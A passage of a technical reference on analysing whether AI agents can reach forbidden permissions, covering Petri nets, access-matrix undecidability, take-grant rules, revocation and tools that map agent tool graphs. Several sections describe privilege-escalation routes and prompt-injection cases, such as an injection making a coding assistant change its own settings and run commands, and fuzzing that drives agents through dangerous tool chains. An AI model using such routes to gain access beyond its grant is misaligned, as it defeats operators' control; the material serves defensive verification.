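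This preparation reduced one example with 100 roles from 250 rules to 20. The tools could not solve the original within 30 minutes, but each solved the reduced version in less than a second. In another example, with 25 roles and 79 rules, 57 rules remained. NuSMV took 73 seconds, while XSB ran out of memory after 17 minutes. XSB's running time grew with the number of reachable states, while NuSMV stores groups of states in a compact form, which works well if the states follow a regular pattern. Seven small examples can't show how the tools would perform on a large company's rules, but they suggest that the number of relevant rules matters more than the total number of roles.

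### Permissions that an agent can spend

If the agent can have several vouchers, the state must include how many it has. The standard model for this is a Petri net, which has a counter for each kind of item and rules, called transitions, that use up some items and produce others. The operator needs to know whether the agent can obtain at least the items in *F*. Computer scientists call this problem coverability.

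A program can answer it by working backwards from *F*. For the production database, the target is one role and one ticket. Since a voucher can become either, the program finds four smallest dangerous holdings:

- one role and one ticket;
- one role and one voucher;
- one ticket and one voucher;
- two vouchers.

An agent is safe if its items include none of these combinations, so an agent can safely hold one voucher but not two. Two agents with one voucher each are unsafe together if they can pass items to each other.

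This method always finishes, because in any infinite list of holdings, some entry must include an earlier one, and the program can discard the later one. It also relies on extra items never preventing a step in a Petri net. However, the list can become extremely long. Results by Richard Lipton in 1976 and Charles Rackoff in 1978 together show that coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. If the operator sets a fixed limit on every counter, the whole state fits in polynomial memory and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

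The operator should define *F* as *at least* certain amounts, because deciding whether an agent can end with *exactly* certain amounts is much harder. Researchers showed in 2021 that the worst-case time for deciding the exact version grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Budgets, refunds and spending caps

A Petri net has no rule that applies only when a counter is zero, and adding such rules can make the check impossible. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this for policies with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The question there is whether a policy ever forbids anything, which matters because a policy's author would want to find rules that can never take effect. This is a reachability question because it asks whether any sequence of actions leads to a state that the policy marks as bad.

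Ray's proof uses two-counter machines, which Marvin Minsky studied in the 1960s. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or checks whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one will halt. Ray turns the machine's program into a policy in which each action executes one instruction and the halt instruction is the bad state. Some sequence of actions reaches the bad state exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such policy whether the bad state is reachable.

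A permission system could have the same features if an agent could spend from and top up two accounts, and some rules, such as one granting an emergency loan, applied only when an account was empty. Real software usually stores a balance in a fixed number of bits, which makes the number of states finite and puts the problem back in PSPACE. That helps little in practice, because two 64-bit balances have 2¹²⁸ combinations. Software can still enforce such a policy while an agent runs, because it then has to follow only one sequence of actions.

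Ray also identifies a class of policies whose analysis is in PSPACE. It covers daily spending caps for each recipient, limits on how often an agent may act, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. The revocation rule needs only a flag that switches on when the user revokes access and never switches off. Daily caps also need a trusted clock to label each payment with its date. The class has four main restrictions:

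- **Counters never go down.** With a cap of $500, every total above 500 has the same effect, so the program can record all of them as 501. If refunds could lower the total, it would need the exact amount to know when the agent was back under the cap.
- **Rules compare a counter only with a fixed number.** If a rule could compare two counters, their difference would act as a counter that goes both up and down. Adding to the first would raise it, adding to the second would lower it, and it would be zero when the two were equal. Two such pairs could run Minsky's machines.
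- **Each payment affects only its own recipient's counter.** Any breach of a recipient's cap then involves payments to that recipient alone, so the program can analyse one recipient instead of every possible combination of recipients.
- **Separate parts of the policy cannot read one another's state.** The program can then look for a violation in each part separately, because any sequence that violates one part is also a possible input to the others.

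For example, a policy that caps each recipient at $500 unless a single company-wide approval lifts the cap would fall outside the class, because the recipient's counter and the approval are in separate parts. Ray doesn't show that every policy outside the class is undecidable, so another method might still work. Even inside the class, the check can be slow, because a cap of about a billion takes only 30 bits to write down, but the program may have to distinguish about a billion totals.

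### What is left after a revocation

Predicting the effect of a revocation requires knowing which grants were made, not just what everyone can do now. Suppose the company grants the deployment role to the release agent, which passes it to the coding agent. In a second version, the company also grants the role directly to the coding agent. In both versions, the two agents have the role and chains of delegation connect the same parties. If the company then revokes its grant to the release agent, the coding agent loses the role in the first version but keeps it in the second.

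*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a record of current access can leave out. It starts with a chain in which the company grants a right to agent 1, agent 1 passes it to agent 2, and so on. It then considers every possible extra grant that skips over at least one agent. None of these shortcuts changes who can reach whom, but each changes the result of some later revocation. If every other grant to an agent is revoked, the agent can still use the right only if the shortcut to it exists.

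With *N* agents there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts. Ten agents have 45, so more than 35 trillion different sets of grants produce the same table of who can reach whom. Storing which grants exist still takes little space. For 1,000 agents and one right, the company needs about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, compared with 1,000 bits if nobody can revoke anything. To find out what a revocation would do, the company can delete the grant from this record and run the graph search again.

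An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the full history. Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after a revocation. GPT-5.6 got both decisions right in 30 of 32 pairs when given the full histories, but in none when given 256-token extracts, because the two extracts in each pair were identical.

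In another test, two smaller models updated their own notes as events arrived. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma got 61. When they received an exact record of the grants instead, they got 94 and 88. Some errors came from missing or invalid notes, but the models also answered incorrectly from notes that contained enough information. In a separate run with Qwen, all eight unauthorised attempts went through when the model's decisions took effect unchecked, but software that checked requests against a trusted record blocked all eight.

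A revocation can also fail to stop work that has already begun. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the action. Shutting down the worker would be wrong if it also had valid work from someone else.

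Their protocol first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. Each provider then installs a barrier that rejects further actions based on that grant, and the protocol accounts for messages still in transit between providers. If a provider can't supply the necessary evidence, the protocol reports "indeterminate" instead of a false confirmation. In their tests, late actions still went through after cancellation alone, or when the protocol withdrew the grant without installing barriers. Late actions were rejected when the protocol both withdrew the grant and installed barriers. A check before the run should therefore count a permission as lost only when every service that accepts it also rejects work left over from the old grant.

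### Forbidding one step after another

Sometimes two actions, *a* and *b*, are each safe alone, but an agent must not do *a* and then *b*. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that a fixed list of allowed tools cannot express this rule. Software that checks only the current action against such a list must give the same answer for *b* whether or not *a* came first. If it allows *b*, it permits the forbidden sequence, and if it rejects *b*, it blocks *b* even when the agent has not done *a*.

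The main example is an agent that may select unreviewed code and may direct production traffic to the selected code, but must record a review in between. The researchers tested several controls on 48 workflows that broke the approved task in some way. With a plain list of allowed actions, 33 workflows reached a forbidden state. A control that also examined the history and the planned next steps prevented all the forbidden states, but it let through 11 workflows that broke other rules, for example by using more resources than approved. The full system stopped all 48 and allowed all 48 harmless counterparts to finish. The researchers built these workflows to test the controls, so the result of 33 out of 48 can't be used to estimate how often real agents reach forbidden states.

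If a list allows both *a* and *b*, a check before the run always reports the sequence as "reachable", since nothing stops the agent from doing one and then the other. To make the sequence impossible, the operator needs a rule that blocks *b* once *a* has happened. The check then has to track whether *a* has happened and look for any way the agent could clear that record, such as starting a new session.

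### Permissions that come back

Some lost permissions return. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied about 31,000 accounts used by software in one organisation's Azure cloud, using roughly 100 snapshots over about a year. Parisel grouped accounts whose sets of permissions had merged over time and drew a graph of the changes in each group. Some sets formed cycles, in which observed changes led from each set to every other and back.

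In the largest group, 132 of roughly 1,200 accounts belonged to cycles in which at least one change had no direct reversal. This pattern recurred when Parisel varied the length of the observation period. Parisel recommends judging an account by the most powerful set in its cycle instead of its current one, because an account that can only read today may belong to a cycle that includes full ownership.

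The evidence is weaker for individual accounts, because the graph combines changes from many accounts and a particular account may never have gone through the whole cycle. Parisel calls the one-way pattern "irreversible escalation", but the definition does not require the one-way change to add any power, and the account can always return by another route. The paper reports 15 accounts with this pattern in a smaller group, but these appear to be five accounts counted three times. Its tests of early detection used the same year of data for both the predictions and the outcomes. The study gives an operator a reason not to treat a permission as gone for good just because the latest snapshot doesn't show it. It can't show that an account is safe, because the graph contains only changes that have already happened.

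### A safe check that ignores losses

An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by checking a simpler system, in which agents never lose anything. This system is a monotone over-approximation of the real one. To build it, the operator changes the rules in three ways:

1. Remove every condition that requires a permission to be absent.
2. Remove every effect that takes a permission away.
3. Treat anything the agent can obtain once as unlimited.

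The remaining rules only add permissions and only require their presence, so the program from the section on joint requirements can compute the closure in linear time. If a forbidden permission is outside this closure, the agent can't obtain it in the real system either.

The proof extends the earlier argument about closures to rules that take permissions away. Let *C* be the closure of the starting set under the simplified rules. If everything the agent holds is in *C*, its next real step needs only permissions in *C*. The simplified rule adds the same permissions as the real one, so those are in *C* too. Losing permissions adds nothing new, so the agent never holds anything outside *C*. If *F* is a combination of permissions, the agent can't obtain it when at least one of them is outside *C*.

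An answer of "reachable" may be a false alarm. The voucher example shows how this happens.

| Step | Holdings in the simplified system | Holdings in the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Voucher | Voucher |
| Exchange the voucher for the role | Voucher, role | Role |
| Exchange the voucher for a ticket | Voucher, role, ticket | Not possible, because the voucher is gone |
| Combine the role and the ticket | Voucher, role, ticket, write access to production | Not possible |

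After an alarm, the operator can replay the sequence under the real rules. If every step works, the agent can reach the forbidden capability. If a step fails, that doesn't prove the system is safe, because the agent may still succeed in a different order, as in the example where it had to request the ticket before the role.

The program can remove some false alarms by tracking a few permissions exactly and simplifying the rest. It makes one copy of the system for each combination of tracked permissions, and records what else the agent might have in each copy. In the voucher example, tracking the voucher and the role takes four copies. The agent starts in the copy with the voucher and without the role. Exchanging the voucher for the role leads to the copy with only the role, while exchanging it for a ticket leads to the copy with neither tracked permission. Neither copy has a voucher left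 to exchange, so the program never finds the role and the ticket together. Tracking only the voucher would not help, because both exchanges would lead to the same copy and the program would combine their results. Tracking *k* permissions takes up to 2ᵏ copies, or 1,024 for ten.

The preparation step of Jha and colleagues is a version of the simplified check with one refinement. If a user starts with a role that nobody can revoke, a rule that requires the user not to have that role can never apply, so the program discards the rule instead of dropping the condition. A model checker can then examine the remaining rules exactly.

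For some policies, ignoring losses always gives a false alarm. The agent can exceed any spending cap if the operator treats its budget as unlimited, and it can always do both *a* and *b* if the operator drops the rule that blocks *b* after *a*. In these cases the program has to track exactly the total spent or whether *a* has happened. For a cap on a total that never goes down, it can use Ray's method and treat all amounts above the cap as a single value.

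## Agents that create new agents, accounts and grants

In the examples so far, the operator could list every permission before the agent started. Suppose the company lets its pipeline create service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people, and grant them roles. The coding agent can run the pipeline, so it can create accounts too. "Account 1 has the deployment role" and "account 2 has the deployment role" are different permissions, and each new account adds another, so the list never ends.

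New accounts do not always make the check harder. If an account can receive only roles that the pipeline already has, and no rule distinguishes one account from another, a thousand accounts can do no more than one. The check gets harder when rules depend on how accounts are related, such as which one owns which, because the accounts can then store an unlimited amount of information.

### The access matrix

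The standard model comes from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976). Its access matrix is a table with a row for each subject (an account or a running program) and a column for each object. The cell for subject *s* and object *o* lists the rights *s* has over *o*. Subjects also count as objects, so one account can have rights over another.

Commands change the matrix. A command has a list of conditions, each requiring a certain right in a certain cell, and a sequence of primitive operations that run if all the conditions hold. There are six primitive operations:

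| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Enter *r* into (*s*, *o*) | Adds a right to a cell |
| Delete *r* from (*s*, *o*) | Removes a right from a cell |
| Create subject | Adds an empty row and column |
| Create object | Adds an empty column |
| Destroy subject | Removes a row and column |
| Destroy object | Removes a column |

The company's pipeline needs two commands:

- *createAccount*(*p*, *q*, *a*): if *p* has the right "run" to the pipeline *q*, create subject *a* and enter "own" into (*p*, *a*);
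- *grantWrite*(*p*, *a*, *d*): if *p* owns *a* and has the right "write" to the database *d*, enter "write" into (*a*, *d*).

The letters are parameters, so the command also works for accounts created after it was written. Conditions can require that a right is present but not that it is absent, and commands contain no loops or branches.

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can add a given right to a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues call such an addition a leak. They point out that leaks are often harmless, since any useful system lets somebody grant rights.

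### How accounts can become a computer's memory

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands. The proof uses an access matrix to imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

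The matrix uses one account for each tape cell. Account 1 owns account 2, account 2 owns account 3, and so on, which puts the cells in order. Each account has a right over itself named after the symbol in its cell. The account for the cell under the head also has a right named after the machine's state, and the last account has a right called "end".

Suppose the machine is in state *q* and reads X in the second cell, and its instructions are to write Y, enter state *p* and move left. The matching command takes two accounts. It checks that the first owns the second and that the second has *q* and X. Then it deletes *q* and X from the second account, adds Y to it, and adds *p* to the first.

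| | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Account 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, *q* | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, *p* | Y | Y | Z, end |

If the head moves right from the last account, another command creates a new account, makes the previous one its owner and transfers the "end" right to the new one. The tape can therefore grow as long as the computation needs. Only one account has a state right at any time, so at most one command can apply, and the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right named after the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state.

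A checker built for one platform can have the same problem. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. The commands for a universal machine form one fixed system, and no algorithm can decide safety for all of that system's starting matrices.

The coding agent's ability to run any program in the pipeline does not make the check undecidable, because the check covers every request the agent could make, however the agent chooses it. The undecidability proof needs access rules that do the computing themselves, by testing and changing rights on accounts that the agent keeps creating.

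A program can still find any leak by trying all sequences of commands in order of length, but it may never stop if there is no leak. Harrison and colleagues compare this to detecting ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can do that for every grammar, but a well-known test certifies most of the grammars people use as unambiguous. They had found no similarly useful test for protection systems.

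Real platforms limit the number of accounts, which makes the question decidable. But even 100 accounts, each with any combination of ten rights over itself, allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different matrices.

### Which restrictions help

Harrison and colleagues analysed systems without creation and systems with one operation per command. *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* (Sandhu, 1991) summarises later results on monotone systems, which never delete or destroy anything.

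| Restriction on the commands | Finding out whether a right can leak |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| No creation | PSPACE-complete |
| One operation per command | NP-complete; polynomial time for any fixed set of commands |
| Monotone, one condition per command | Decidable |
| Monotone, two conditions per command | Undecidable |

If each command performs only one operation, no command can both create an account and link it to its creator. Every new account therefore starts with no rights, and nobody has rights over it. Commands treat all such accounts the same way, so one new account can represent all of them.

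The problem is still NP-complete because a single command may have many parameters. For example, a command may require 300 accounts that all have rights over one another, and finding them is as hard as finding the 300 mutual friends in Fortnow's example. If the commands are fixed, so is the number of parameters, and the check takes polynomial time in the size of the matrix. Harrison and colleagues considered systems with one operation per command too restricted to be useful. The company's *createAccount* command doesn't fit that restriction, because it both creates an account and records its owner.

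The difference between the last two rows resembles the step from single-input rules to conjunctive rules. When the list of permissions is fixed, that step raises the complexity of the check only from NL to P, because the closure can't grow larger than the list. When agents can create new agents, accounts or grants, the closure has no such limit. Also, a command with one condition can look at only one cell, while a command with two can follow a link and test what is at the other end, as in "*a* owns *b*, and *b* has the right X".

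The simulation above changed the tape by deleting rights, but a monotone system can instead write each new version of the tape on fresh accounts. The old versions remain and do no harm. According to a lecture from Purdue University, the monotone case can also encode Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings that no algorithm can solve in general. The lecture lists the difficulty of the safety question with only one or two kinds of right as an open problem.

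Almost any useful rule for passing rights to new accounts needs two conditions. *grantWrite* must test both that *p* owns *a* and that *p* has the right, because it has to work for accounts that don't exist yet. In the permission graph, a single-input rule was enough to pass the deployment role from the release agent to the test agent, because the operator had written both names into it. Some systems with two-condition rules are still decidable, as the take-grant model below shows.

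### What counts as a leak

The 1976 definition of a leak includes cases where an agent only regains a right it started with. Suppose the coding agent starts with write access to the staging database, one command can remove that access, and another can restore it. The restoring command counts as a leak because it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it just before.

Tripunitara and Li found in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this detail invalidates one of the original proofs. To show that the one-operation case is in NP, Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest leaking sequence never includes a deletion, but in the staging example it must remove the right before restoring it. Tripunitara and Li note that several textbooks had copied the faulty proof.

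The theorem still holds. The corrected proof shows that a shortest leaking sequence needs only a few deletions, destructions and creations, so it remains short enough to verify in polynomial time.

They prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it *at the start*. The original proof works under that definition. The definitions also treat temporary rights differently, such as when nobody has production access at the start and one command gives it to an account for a single job, then removes it when the job ends.

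| Question | Staging access removed and restored | Production access during one command |
|---|---|---|
| Can the right enter a cell that lacked it just before? | Yes | Yes |
| After some command, can a cell contain the right that lacked it at the start? | No | No |
| Does the account have the right at the start or after some command? | Yes, from the start | No |

The last row, the reachability question from the beginning of this reference, gives the wrong answer for the temporary grant if the job can use its production access while it runs. *On Protection in Operating Systems*, a 1975 conference paper by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, compared a command that grants a right and removes it before finishing to a "neat burglar" who leaves no trace. Tripunitara and Li object that counting rights in the middle of a command implies an odd system, in which an account could use a right even if the command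 that granted it later failed. An operator can avoid the dispute by modelling the grant, the job and the removal as separate commands. The check then examines a state in which the account has production access.

Tripunitara and Li also proved that the question is still undecidable when it is about what an account or object has gained since the start. Other researchers had assumed this without proving it.

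Harrison and colleagues proposed checking a particular object by placing a marker on it, but Tripunitara and Li found that this fails if the object does not exist yet. They give the example of a configuration file that a program creates when it finds none. An agent that is allowed to create its own configuration file could pass a check that covers only existing files.

### Take and grant

The take-grant model allows unlimited creation, yet a program can check it in linear time. Researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result, to find out what happens under one particular set of rules. The model is a graph in which an edge from *x* to *y* lists the rights that *x* has to *y*. Some nodes are subjects, which can act, and others are passive objects such as files. A subject *x* can use four rules:

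- **take:** if *x* has the right "take" to *y*, it can copy any right that *y* has;
- **grant:** if *x* has the right "grant" to *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has;
- **create:** *x* can create a new node and have any rights to it;
- **remove:** *x* can give up any of its own rights to another node.

Suppose there are only two rights: the coding agent has the grant right to the release agent, and the release agent can write to the production database. Without creation, the coding agent could never get production access, because the grant right only lets it pass rights to the release agent. With creation, it can get access in four steps, using a pattern from Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980).

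| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding agent | Creates a mailbox, with take and grant rights to it |
| 2 | Coding agent | Gives the release agent the grant right to the mailbox |
| 3 | Release agent | Gives the mailbox write access to production |
| 4 | Coding agent | Takes write access to production from the mailbox |

The mailbox lets rights travel backwards along the grant edge. A similar method works for take edges, so the direction of a take or grant edge between two subjects no longer matters. When every node is a subject, an agent can get a right to a target exactly when a chain of take and grant edges, in any direction, connects it to a subject that already has that right. The check is then a search in an undirected graph, which by Reingold's theorem can be done in logarithmic space (L). Letting agents create nodes therefore gives them more ways to get rights,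 but in theory it also makes the check easier than it is for a directed permission graph.

Files complicate the search because they can't act. A path through files connects two agents only if one can take rights along the whole path, or if each can take rights along its own side as far as a single grant edge between them. A program can handle these patterns by adding a small label to each node, as with delegation depths. Bishop proves the exact conditions in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, and they take linear time to check.

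The new nodes add little difficulty because they can only relay rights. In the Turing machine simulation, an account with X led to a different command from an account with Y, but in take-grant only the take and grant rights affect which steps are possible. The create rule adds both a node and an edge, so the rules are not all mono-operational, meaning one primitive operation each, and this property can't be why the check is easy, as Bishop claims it is.

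The test assumes that everyone cooperates, which suits a worst-case check but may be too pessimistic. In the example, the release agent has to give the mailbox production access. Snyder defines theft as getting a right without any original holder granting it. For theft to be possible, the thief must be able to get the take right to one of those holders. Nobody has that right to the release agent, so the coding agent can't steal production access, although it can receive it. Under this definition, the release agent could still be tricked into helping in other ways.

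Snyder also gives a method for finding the smallest number of subjects that must act, which is two here. An attacker using prompt injection would have to influence that many agents.

An agent can also receive data from a source it can never gain the right to read. If the release agent can read production data and write to a file that the coding agent reads, the coding agent can learn the data without access to the database. Bishop adds rules for such flows, and whether data can reach an agent this way can also be checked in linear time. An operator who wants to keep an agent from knowing something needs these extra rules.

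### Systems based on ownership

In discretionary access control, the owner of a resource decides who may use it. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm that decides safety for the scheme of Graham and Denning, which they believe was the first discretionary scheme. The algorithm takes at most cubic time in the size of the input. Some researchers have asserted that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, as it is in the access matrix model. Li and Tripunitara call this a myth and suspect it arose because people wrongly equated the two.

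Each account in the scheme has exactly one owner, except for a special top-level account. An owner can grant rights over whatever it owns, and a right may carry a copy flag that lets its holder pass it on. If an owner deletes an account, the owner inherits everything that account owned.

The operator names the accounts that it trusts not to make changes, and asks whether account *s* can ever get the right *r* to object *o*. If *s* already has the right, the answer is yes. Otherwise, as long as at least one account is untrusted, the answer for an ordinary right is yes in three cases:

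- *o* does not exist yet, so an untrusted account can create it and grant *r*;
- an untrusted account has *r* to *o* with the copy flag;
- an untrusted account owns *o*, or owns the account that owns it, or appears anywhere further up that chain.

In all other cases *s* can never get *r*. Suppose a platform account owns the production database and the head of operations owns the platform account. The operator trusts both, and nobody else has a copyable right to the database. The pipeline can then create any number of accounts without opening a route to the database, because none of them is in the chain of owners above it. But if the pipeline created the platform account, it owns that account, and anyone who controls the pipeline can delete the account and inherit the database.

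The same example shows why an operator must keep trusted accounts in the matrix. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting them before the check, but Li and Tripunitara point out that an account can serve as an intermediary without starting any change itself. Deleting the platform account would remove the chain from the pipeline to the database, and the check could miss the danger.

Li and Tripunitara argue that the access matrix is a language for describing many schemes, including some that have nothing to do with ownership. A single command in that language can't express the rule that an owner inherits everything from a deleted account, because this would require a loop. Their argument is convincing for schemes with a fixed, simple set of commands, but it doesn't cover a platform on which administrators can write arbitrary new ones.

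### Giving every account a type

Another way to control creation is to give each account a permanent type and list which types can create which others, as Sandhu's schematic protection model does. In this model, an account can copy a right to another account only if it holds a copyable version of the right, the two accounts are linked, and a rule allows that kind of right to pass between accounts of their types.

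Safety is decidable if the creation rules contain no cycle. For example, a lead agent might create workers, and workers might create service accounts, which can create nothing. Each chain of creations then has at most three members, including the lead agent. If service accounts could create lead agents, the chain could continue forever. Sandhu reports that safety is undecidable when arbitrary cycles are allowed. Safety remains decidable in some systems where a type can create only more of itself.

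If the creation rules have no cycles, a program can create one sample account of every allowed type for each creator and check the resulting finite set. One sample is enough because the model never removes rights and its rules treat accounts of the same type alike. The number of samples can still grow quickly. If there are ten types and each can create all the later ones, a single account of the first type leads to 512 accounts, including itself.

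Sandhu shows that the model's efficiently decidable cases can represent take-grant systems and the Bell-LaPadula model, which was designed for classified information. A typed version of the access matrix, introduced in 1992, is also decidable if nothing is ever removed and types cannot create one another in a cycle.

### Where agent platforms fit

Sub-agents are usually an easy case. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, sub-agents could not start further sub-agents, and each received all of the main agent's tools unless its definition listed fewer. This is a typed system with two types and no cycle. Longer chains would not make the check much harder if each sub-agent received only permissions that its parent had, because the parent could take the same steps itself. The operator could then use one node to represent the parent and all its descendants.

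That shortcut fails when a rule requires different accounts. Suppose the company requires someone other than the requester to approve each production change, and any service account can approve. The coding agent can request a change, create a new account and use it to approve the request. A check that merged the two accounts would miss this. If new accounts are otherwise interchangeable and no rule requires more than *k* different accounts, the operator should include *k* new ones in the model.

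Cloud accounts tend to resemble the ownership and take-grant models. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, normally lets users create a role only if they already have every permission in it. But anyone who can start a program in a namespace (a separate area for a project) can run it under any service account there. This is a confused deputy, so the operator needs to add an edge from "start a program" to each of those accounts. In AWS, administrators can require each role that a user creates to have a chosen permission boundary.

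When an agent registers a tool, it may add a new rule as well as a new node. The first version of MCP let a server announce during a session that its list of tools had changed. If the agent can add tools only from a fixed catalogue, the operator can include the whole catalogue in the check. If it can add any server, no list of tools is complete, so the operator has to assume that a new tool can do anything allowed by its credentials, network access and the account it runs under.

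An agent can gain capabilities in a similar way by editing its configuration. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that let a prompt injection make it change its own settings and run commands without asking the user. The rule needs one edge, from "edit the settings" to "run commands as the user". The check stays easy even though the agent can write endless settings files, because none of them lets it do more than the user's account permits.

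Platforms come closer to the undecidable case when their rules compare accounts that the agent has created. For example, an AWS policy can require a tag on the caller to match a tag on the resource before allowing an action. An agent that can create roles and choose their tags can link them into chains, much like the accounts that represented a tape. Limits on the number of roles keep the question decidable in theory, but an exact check could still be far too slow.

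An operator can still reliably rule out a forbidden capability by merging accounts, as long as the rules only test for rights or tags that are present. The analysis uses one account to represent all those that a given command can create, ignores deletions, and computes the closure. Any real sequence of steps also works in the merged system, because the merged account has every right that any of the accounts it represents could have. For a fixed set of commands, the calculation takes polynomial time. It can raise false alarms when the rights needed for the capability belong to separate accounts that can never combine them.

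## Finding the edges in real agent systems

The checks so far start from a complete list of rules, which real systems don't come with. An operator has to assemble one from the permissions administrators have declared, the tools' published descriptions, the program code, and logs of earlier runs.

A method for finding edges can be measured by its precision, the share of the edges it reports that exist, and its recall, the share of existing edges that it reports. An extra edge can cause a false alarm that takes somebody an afternoon to investigate, while a missing edge can make the check report "unreachable" when the agent has a route to the forbidden capability. That can be worse than having no check, because the operator relies on the result.

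Small gaps in recall add up along a route. In the coding agent's original graph, the route to the production database has four edges, and if any one of them were left out, the check would wrongly pass the agent. A method that finds each edge with probability 95%, independently of the others, finds all four only 81% of the time. For a route of ten edges, this falls to 60%. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because a researcher has to find the edges that the method missed, not just inspect the ones it reported.

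### Declared permissions

An operator can start by exporting the permissions that cloud accounts, authorization servers and databases enforce. For the coding agent, these exports would supply only part of the graph.

| Edge | Where an operator could find it |
|---|---|
| Read the repository → pipeline token | The contents of a configuration file |
| Pipeline token → run the pipeline | The pipeline's access settings |
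| Run the pipeline → read the build logs | The pipeline's documentation or tool description |
| Run the pipeline → deployment role | The pipeline's deployment settings |
| Read the build logs → pipeline token | The contents of the logs |
| Deployment role → either database (two edges) | The role's policy |

Both edges into the token depend on what someone saved in a file, and no permission system records that. A secret scanner, which searches files for text that looks like a credential, can find many saved credentials, but it misses formats it doesn't know and anything people save after the scan.

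Saved credentials are common. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) reports that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The figure comes from Token Security, which sells protection against this problem. A list of OAuth grants would leave out those connections.

### Tool descriptions

An operator can compare the tool descriptions that MCP servers publish to find tools whose output another tool accepts. For example, a search tool may return web addresses that a download tool takes as input.

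In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons on a large scale, but their purpose was to generate practice tasks for training agents. When their exploring model picked tools at random, successive calls were unrelated, and nearly all the tasks this produced needed only one step. They therefore asked a language model to judge, for pairs of tools, whether the second could use the first one's output. The resulting graph covers 993 tools on 240 servers and has about 83,000 directed edges, 64,000 of them with medium or high confidence.

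That is about 8% of all ordered pairs, but each tool still has more than 80 successors on average. If the edges were spread at random, almost every tool could reach almost every other in two steps.

Firefly's edges show where data can go, not what the agent is permitted to do. Firefly left out servers that require a login, so an agent connected to the rest can call any of the 993 tools from the start, and a permission graph would need no edges among them. Firefly's edges matter to the check when the data is a credential, or when the forbidden capability is itself about data, such as getting customer records to an outside address. In the second case, the operator can add a node for each place the records could be and search the graph as before.

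A tool's description contains only what its developer chose to write. For example, a tool described as converting documents may pass the file name to a system command, and only the code would show that.

### Program code

Most developers build agents with a framework, a code library that connects a model to tools, memory and other agents. These connections are hard to find with ordinary code analysers, which trace calls from one function to another. The line of code that gives an agent its tools doesn't call them, because the framework does that later, when the model outputs a request for one.

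*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) finds the edges using definitions of 143 constructs from five frameworks. Its program reads Python source code, traces each name back to its definition, and builds a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and controls such as approvals. The edges show which components belong together, which can start others, and where data can flow. In the paper's example, one agent can search the web and hand over to a second, which can send email if a person approves. The approval becomes a node between the second agent and the email tool. A path query passes through that node, so it treats the email tool as reachable. This is the right assumption if the person might approve anything, but a conjunctive rule would be more accurate if the approval is truly independent.

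The main query looks for prompt text that can influence an agent and shape the arguments it passes to a sensitive tool. It flagged 238 of 5,399 public projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real risks. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than its classification implied. Some of these tools could only read files, and others were restricted calculators. So 98 of the 100 paths were real, and most of the false alarms came from the list of dangerous tools.

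Unusually, the team also looked for risks the program had missed. They found 9 among 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which the program had reported nothing. Among other things, the program had failed to follow tools that the code attached while running and developers' own wrappers around commands.

The program's recall can't be calculated from this 9% alone, because it also depends on how many unflagged agents there were. If there were 2,000, the program would have missed about 180 risks, roughly as many as it correctly found, and its recall would be about half. Because the sample was only 100 agents, the 95% interval for the 9% is wide, at about 4% to 16%. On these figures, an operator who treated every unflagged agent with powerful tools as safe would be wrong about one time in eleven.

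Speed was not a problem. The median project took 14 seconds, and breadth-first search can handle even the largest graph, with 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges, almost instantly.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, start from dangerous tools, work backwards, and then test the routes they find. They studied 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. Their method has five steps:

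1. Mark a tool as dangerous if its input can affect a risky operation, such as a system command or a database query. This marked 199 tools.
2. Draw an edge between two tools if the second can take a value that the first returns, or if the first can save something that the second can read or run.
3. Ask a language model to discard chains that don't look like part of a sensible task. This left 2,388 chains.
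4. Write a request that should make the agent use the tools in the right order, and revise it each time the agent does something else. For 2,213 chains, the final request worked five times in a row.
5. Run the agent with test inputs and look for evidence of a harmful effect.

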